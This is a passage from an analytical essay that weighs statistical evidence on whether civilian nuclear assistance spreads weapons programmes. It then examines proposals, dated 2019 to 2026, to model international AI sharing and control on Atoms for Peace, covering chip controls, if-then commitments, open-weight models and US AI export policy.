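| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 | 1.4 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 | 13.6 |
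| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 | 1.9 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 | 13.1 |

The comparison depends on about fifteen weapons programmes. Countries with an operating power reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than other countries. If reactors under construction also count, countries with reactors started programmes two and a half times as often as countries without.

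The only programme that began with a reactor already operating was Argentina's, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. Without it, the rate for countries with operating reactors would be zero. Pakistan could raise the rate instead. Miller dates the operation of its Karachi power station from December 1972, eleven months after the weapons programme began, but the reactor first started up in 1971. Using the earlier date would reverse the result, because countries with operating reactors would then have two programmes and a rate of 0.34%, against 0.23% for those without.

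The broader measure is just as fragile. If reactors made no difference, chance alone would put four or more of the fifteen programmes in the reactor group about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One of the four was Iran's, which began while work on the Bushehr power station was suspended. Leaving Iran out raises the figure to about 25%. In Miller's slightly more elaborate model, the figure rises from 9% to 26%.

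Adding a country would have the opposite effect. Miller names five countries that began power programmes before weapons programmes: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. His statistics include only about four of them, probably because he measures reactors a year before the weapons programme begins. With all five in the reactor group, the figure would be about 3%, and the link would count as significant.

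Countries that build power reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without the reactors. Miller therefore ran nine models, using three measures of nuclear power and three sets of controls. The estimated effect of nuclear power was negative in seven models and statistically significant in none. In the model that counts reactors under construction and controls for wealth and industry, a power programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while a large industrial base multiplies them by about seven.

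Miller admits that a real effect is hard to detect with so few cases. His results are good evidence that power programmes do not commonly lead to weapons programmes, but much weaker evidence that the effect is zero. An increase of 40% would matter to a government deciding whether to sell a reactor.

Miller also looked at whether a power programme helps a country that is already seeking a bomb to get one. Four of nine countries with power programmes succeeded, compared with three of eight without. Miller puts North Korea in the group without, because work had barely begun on the foreign power reactors it was promised. If North Korea is moved to the other group, the success rates become 50% with a programme and 29% without. Even that gap could easily be due to chance.

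### Scrutiny and sanctions

Miller attributes the weak link to the scrutiny and risk of sanctions that come with a power programme. He tested for scrutiny using sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons.

| American assessment of the weapons programme | Country with a power programme | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated it | 14.8% | 51.5% |
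| Overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Got it about right | 37% | 33% |

American analysts were thus much less likely to underestimate countries with power reactors, but hardly more accurate about them. They seem to have been more suspicious rather than better informed. Suspicion can still make it harder to build a bomb, because it brings inspections and diplomatic pressure, and a secret programme can benefit when it is absent. In 1983, for example, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that progress would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was already working on enrichment. The sample may be skewed, however, because governments choose which assessments to declassify.

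Among countries seeking weapons, those with nuclear power programmes also faced American sanctions more often, in 29% of years compared with 8.9% for those without.

Sweden shows how a country can come to depend on foreign nuclear supplies. In the late 1940s its officials planned a civilian programme that would produce electricity and, as a side effect, plutonium for weapons. But the heavy water for the reactors came from the United States, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that ordinary-water reactors would be cheaper, but these needed American enriched fuel, which came with inspections. The civilian programme was meant to make a bomb easier to build, but its reliance on American supplies made it harder. Sweden also had other reasons to give up the bomb.

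Taiwan's officials discussed the same problem in 1977, when the United States was pressing them over their nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

Sweden and Taiwan were both friendly to the United States, as Miller acknowledges, so they were unusually easy to influence. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all got the bomb while they had power programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions against India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important. Dependence on imported fuel restrains a government only if the supplier is willing to stop deliveries.

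### Help that slows a programme down

Two other political scientists doubt that even direct help with weapons technology reliably speeds up a programme. One of them, Alexander Montgomery, stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain by running equipment and cannot get from drawings. A country that buys machines without this skill may struggle to use them. In *Stop Helping Me* (2013) he argues that assistance can impede a programme. Libya fits his argument, since it bought centrifuge technology and a weapon design from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network but never produced enriched uranium for a bomb.

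Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that many programmes fail because political leaders interfere with their scientists, a problem that imported equipment does not fix. He has also used the history of Yugoslavia to argue that training abroad can draw away a country's best scientists. GAO's interviews with foreign researchers in the United States suggested the same.

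Kroenig replies that a supplier can send people as well as machines. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan in the early 1980s until an enrichment plant was fully working. The two views are partly compatible, because sensitive assistance can raise the average chance of success and still be wasted in a badly run programme. Eight of the twelve recipients in Kroenig's study have never built a bomb.

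### Which findings can be true together

| Study | Help measured | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian agreements of all kinds | Seeking and getting the bomb | Both more likely, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapon-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Getting the bomb | Much more likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Seeking the bomb | More likely |
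| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | Seeking and getting the bomb | No significant difference |

Kroenig's and Miller's findings hardly conflict, because a reprocessing plant gives a government very different capabilities from a power station that runs on imported fuel. Brown and Kaplow's result fits both, since fuel-cycle skills are closer to what a bomb programme needs than electricity generation is.

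The apparent disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller arises partly because they classify some of the same countries differently. Egypt and Iraq, for example, signed civilian nuclear agreements in the 1950s and later sought weapons, but did not begin building a power reactor in the twentieth century. They support Fuhrmann's finding that agreements come before weapons programmes, while Miller counts them as countries that sought weapons without nuclear power. Miller thinks both findings can be true, because a power programme attracts more attention than a cooperation agreement and gives a government more to lose.

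The disagreement between Fuhrmann and Kroenig is harder to resolve. If Fuhrmann is right, a supplier that refuses to sell reprocessing plants but trains scientists and builds small reactors is still helping nuclear weapons spread. Kroenig left this kind of help out of his measure, so his results cannot show that it is harmless. Miller did not test it either. Of the four studies, only Fuhrmann's directly measures the usual Atoms for Peace package of an agreement, a research reactor and some training. It is also the study most exposed to reverse causation.

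The practical effect of civilian help also depends on the underlying risk. Fifteen weapons programmes in about 6,200 country-years is a rate of 0.24% a year, or about 5% over twenty years. If civilian help doubled that risk, more than 90% of recipients would still not start a weapons programme in twenty years. A supplier dealing with one country might accept those odds, but the United States had agreements with dozens. With forty recipients, doubling the risk would mean about two additional weapons programmes in that time.

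All four studies count weapons programmes or finished bombs, so they miss countries that stop just short of either. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a weapon, and fifteen of them had nuclear power programmes. Some may gain influence from being able to build a bomb quickly, a possibility Fuhrmann examined in *Influence without Arms* (2024). Miller replies that a country without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war, which is true but does not address Wohlstetter's point about warning time.

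## Atoms for Peace in arguments about sharing AI, 2019–2026

Since 2019, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which countries would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for help with useful AI. The proposals differ on what the limits should cover, and critics doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI.

### Two versions of the bargain

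The political scientist Patrick Roberts (2019) wrote *AI for Peace* in response to a call for ideas from an American government commission, and focused mainly on military AI. He suggested that the United States offer peaceful applications of AI, for example in farming and medicine, to countries that agreed to join global controls. The controls might make humans responsible for any military attack and require a reliable off switch. Inspectors could read code that was already public, but governments would need less direct ways to check secret code.

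Roberts admits that India and Pakistan used technology from Atoms for Peace in their weapons programmes. He thinks the programme still made the world safer, because it prepared the way for the IAEA, inspections and the NPT. But Canada and the United States had agreed to supply India's CIRUS reactor and its heavy water before the IAEA existed. Roberts expects AI inspection to take time as well, so a government that followed the nuclear example would again hand over technology before anyone could check how the recipient used it.

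Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers a fuller plan. O'Keefe, who used to work at the AI company OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to found a club whose members make three commitments:

1. They regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes.
2. The members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
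3. They act together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips and access to cloud computing.

The plan depends on control of chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value, so the club could cut off chip supplies to a member that broke the rules. A central body would set safety standards, national governments would apply them, and the body's experts and other members would check compliance.

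The terms of O'Keefe's club are closer to the NPT than to the American agreements of 1955. A country that leased reactor fuel in 1955 made promises only about what the United States had supplied, whereas a member of the club would have to regulate all frontier AI on its territory. But unlike the NPT, which let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, the plan would require the United States to regulate its own developers. O'Keefe concedes that governments may be lenient with their leading companies, and even more lenient with AI they develop themselves. He also thinks the plan would be much weaker if China built its own advanced chip industry and did not join.

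### Limits triggered by dangerous capabilities

In their 2025 series *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and her co-author are more doubtful about copying the programme. They argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe, so it is hard to specify what a country would give up. Competition also makes it hard for the leading countries and companies to credibly promise to put safety first. Restrictions on chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and provoke an arms race.

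Some proposals would limit capabilities instead of hardware, through "if-then commitments". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place. For example, a company might promise that if tests showed a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it would not release the model until it had blocked that use. Development could otherwise continue.

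The NPT's ban on civilian as well as military nuclear explosives is such a rule. A rule about capabilities would leave most AI unrestricted, which should make it easier for developing countries to accept. But an inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, while a test that fails to find a dangerous capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, since better instructions or further training may bring it out later. The commitments would therefore need a wide margin for error, and rival governments would have to trust one another's tests.

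### The objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. It groups them by subject: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Few concern Atoms for Peace directly. Hatz cites only O'Keefe and an article by Law and Ho for comparisons with the circumstances of Eisenhower's speech. Law and Ho's article is about the IAEA's double task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology.

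Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology, because people can draw concepts such as deterrence from it, learn which policies failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. One of the studies Hatz reviewed uses the failure of the Baruch Plan to warn that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The same objection could be raised against O'Keefe's club, because its founders would be the countries that already control the chips. The review is weaker evidence on whether nuclear comparisons generally help, because Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth or making recommendations.

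Critics most often object that AI is a general-purpose technology. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. No comparable line separates peaceful from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs can also help people who want to do harm. O'Keefe accepts that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them blocks more of those uses.

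The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is clearer now than it was to suppliers in the 1950s. At that time, American officials promoted civilian reprocessing, and their 20% limit on enrichment was a compromise. Governments might likewise agree on a workable line for AI, though they would have no physical quantity like enrichment to base it on.

A second objection is that AI's inputs are harder to control than nuclear ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect than radioactive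 material.

These are good reasons to expect chip controls to fail eventually. But O'Keefe notes that one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and no single company has ever dominated uranium to that degree. The critics in AI Frontiers accept that export controls can give a country a temporary advantage. Withholding nuclear technology often gained suppliers no more than that. Without Canadian and American help, India would probably still have tested a bomb, but some years later.

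Roberts acknowledged in 2019 that the role of private companies is another difference. The US Atomic Energy Commission owned the fuel it leased in 1955, but private companies own the leading American AI models, so the US government cannot simply give them away. But by the 1970s nuclear exports had also become largely a private business, which governments controlled through licences and loans. The difference is therefore a stronger argument against copying the policy of 1955 than against copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Copying the later approach also carries a risk, because competition between reactor companies weakened the conditions that governments attached to nuclear exports.

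AI Frontiers also points out that AI's value to a state grows gradually, whereas even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb changes a country's position. That gradual growth makes it hard to say when a country has broken a bargain. The IAEA can compare a missing quantity of plutonium with the amount needed for a bomb, but AI inspectors would have no similar figure to use.

### What there is to share

The early proposals said little about what recipients would actually get. Stephen Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, summarise a 2025 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute known as GovAI. They distinguish three approaches:

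- A country can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training.
- It can share access to finished systems, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries.
- It can share the income from AI, perhaps through a global fund.

The choice of what to share depends on the motive. A government that wants to develop its own AI needs resources, which are also the most useful for making something dangerous. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility and carries little direct risk, but it leaves a poor country dependent on other people's technology. The GovAI researchers also warn that sharing schemes may be unnecessary where the market already spreads AI.

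Rich countries also have strategic reasons to share AI, since doing so might win them partners, persuade other countries to accept safety standards, or make rivals less afraid of losing the race. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that American rivalry with China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Eisenhower's officials had similarly mixed motives, and they too preferred to choose which countries they supplied.

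The moral case for sharing technology does not depend on strategy. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Their five arguments are based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, the shared origins of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They admit that the human-rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that some of the others apply only to certain technologies.

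The paper's opening examples are obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for over a century, and the modern car seat belt, which Volvo let other manufacturers use free of charge. Neither had a serious military use, so they leave out the difficult part of the nuclear case. But a claim to benefit from a technology is different from a claim to possess it. Hospitals could use radioactive isotopes without a reactor, and a clinic could use a medical AI system without having the model on its own computers.

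### What a supplier can take back

O'Keefe worries that a country might accept AI assistance, then leave the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it had received. Weights are the trained numbers that make a model work, and anyone with a copy can run the model. He therefore wants benefits that remain useful to the recipient but do little damage if that country breaks its promises. The table applies this test to the main kinds of transfer.

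| What the supplier provides | Nuclear example | AI example | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuing service | Future fuel deliveries | Use of a model on the supplier's own computers | Yes, quickly |
| Goods in the recipient's country | Leased fuel, reactors | Chips in a foreign data centre | Only if the recipient cooperates |
| Knowledge and copies | Training, published science | Training, published research, open-weight models | No |

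A company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account almost immediately, but it can't take back answers the customer has already received. With enough of those answers, the customer could train its own model. The company also has to know who its customers are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends checking the identity of people who use frontier systems through the cloud and limiting what they can ask and how often, in addition to controlling the computing power needed for training.

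Goods abroad are harder to recover. The United States had a legal right to the return of leased fuel, but that right was of little use if a government refused to give the fuel back. In 1990 Iraq planned to put French and Soviet reactor fuel into a bomb. Chips in a foreign data centre pose the same problem, although they go out of date and their owner will eventually want new ones. O'Keefe mentions hardware that would block certain uses of exported chips, but calls the idea speculative.

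The ability to withdraw help also has drawbacks. The GovAI researchers note that it makes recipients dependent, and that frontier countries can use this dependence to influence them. And a supplier loses some of that influence each time it uses it. When the United States suspended new fuel contracts in 1974, European enrichment companies found customers more easily, and Iran later cited broken fuel contracts when it defended its own enrichment. A country that fears losing access to American AI has a similar reason to build its own.

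### The argument over open release

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can run and modify it. Publishing the weights is the most generous form of sharing and the hardest to reverse. Supporters mainly argue that it lets outsiders examine the model, increases competition between companies, and makes users less dependent on a few suppliers. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that AI is concentrating power in a handful of companies, and describes open models as a way for countries with little computing power to adapt existing tools.

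Nuclear history gives some support to the argument about scrutiny. In their work on the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation. Secrecy also failed to keep bomb designs from Soviet spies, and AI companies may also fail to protect their weights. But the case for publishing research and test results is stronger than the case for publishing weights, because scientists can criticise a design without everyone having a working copy.

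The argument about competition has weaker support. Competition among nuclear suppliers gave buyers more choice but helped some of them avoid inspections. The argument about dependence has the best support, since nuclear suppliers did stop deliveries and change their terms after a sale. But independence from suppliers also let India use its own uranium in CIRUS and avoid Canadian controls on the fuel.

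Opponents stress that publication is permanent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) favours wider public access but lists more opportunities for misuse and less clear responsibility among the risks of openness. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. If testers discover a dangerous capability after release, an if-then commitment comes too late.

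Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who see nothing in nuclear weapons comparable to the public release of a powerful AI model. North Korea is a partial comparison from the civilian programme, because its reactor and reprocessing plant resembled published European designs. But North Korea still needed uranium, trained engineers and many years of construction. Someone who downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, which is a much larger head start.

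In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that every country able to build nuclear weapons had done so, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Reassuringly, many countries have held back since. But those countries had governments that could negotiate, accept inspectors and fear sanctions, whereas an open-weight model is also available to individuals who have none of these reasons for restraint.

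The danger of releasing a model therefore depends largely on what it adds. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* recommends judging how much risk an open model adds compared with closed models and existing technology. By that standard, releasing a model no more capable than those already public does little harm, while the first open release of a dangerous capability could do a great deal. The comparison should also cover the next few years, because people will keep modifying the model as their tools improve.

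### What countries can get in late 2026

The largest official programme is American, and its main purpose is to win markets. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications. By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups of companies, whose exports get priority in official reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

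Being selected did not mean that a company had approval for any particular sale. The Chinese news site Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that companies could apply for specific export opportunities from 30 November. Federal help remains conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). The 2025 order requires the packages to comply with American export controls and end-user rules. Unlike O'Keefe's plan, the order does not require buyers to regulate frontier AI at home, and in this respect the programme resembles the nuclear agreements of 1955.

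Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They want it to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft. If they are right, the government is giving up a chance to ask for something in return for its support.

The controls on who can use American chips are changing too. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to sort countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips to strike deals with countries that might otherwise lean towards China. It thought that too much control would make American companies lose foreign markets and slow AI development, but that removing most controls would also bring serious risks.

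On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop customers in a restricted country from getting round the ban on shipping chips there by renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. It also requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department has begun to regulate the use of a service as well as the shipment of goods, which matters because remote access is the easiest form of help for suppliers to stop.

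Large sales are going ahead through agreements with individual governments. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with Qatar that would allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). In January Qatar and Israel had joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, 2026). In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

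CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to build secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended giving partners useful applications so that they would feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Nuclear suppliers used the same reasoning when they offered reactor fuel to countries that might otherwise have built enrichment plants. These offers worked best with customers that trusted the supplier.

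Companies make their own offers to governments. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering countries help with local data centres and versions of its chatbot ChatGPT adapted to their needs, and in return it expected them to invest in its own data-centre project. A local data centre gives the host country more control than an ordinary subscription does, but as long as the company keeps the model's weights, it can stop providing the model.

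China's best-known contribution is its open-weight models. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models on similar terms. The Chinese government promised AI training for developing countries in 2024, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A foreign user needs no agreement with Beijing to use an open Chinese model, so Beijing cannot withdraw the model later.

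Open models weaken any bargain that offers access to AI in exchange for restrictions. GovAI researchers reported in 2025 that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. A government that dislikes American conditions can use one of these models instead, much as Argentina bought a heavy-water plant from Switzerland when Canada asked for wider inspections. But the government will still need chips to serve a whole country, and American companies design most of the best ones.
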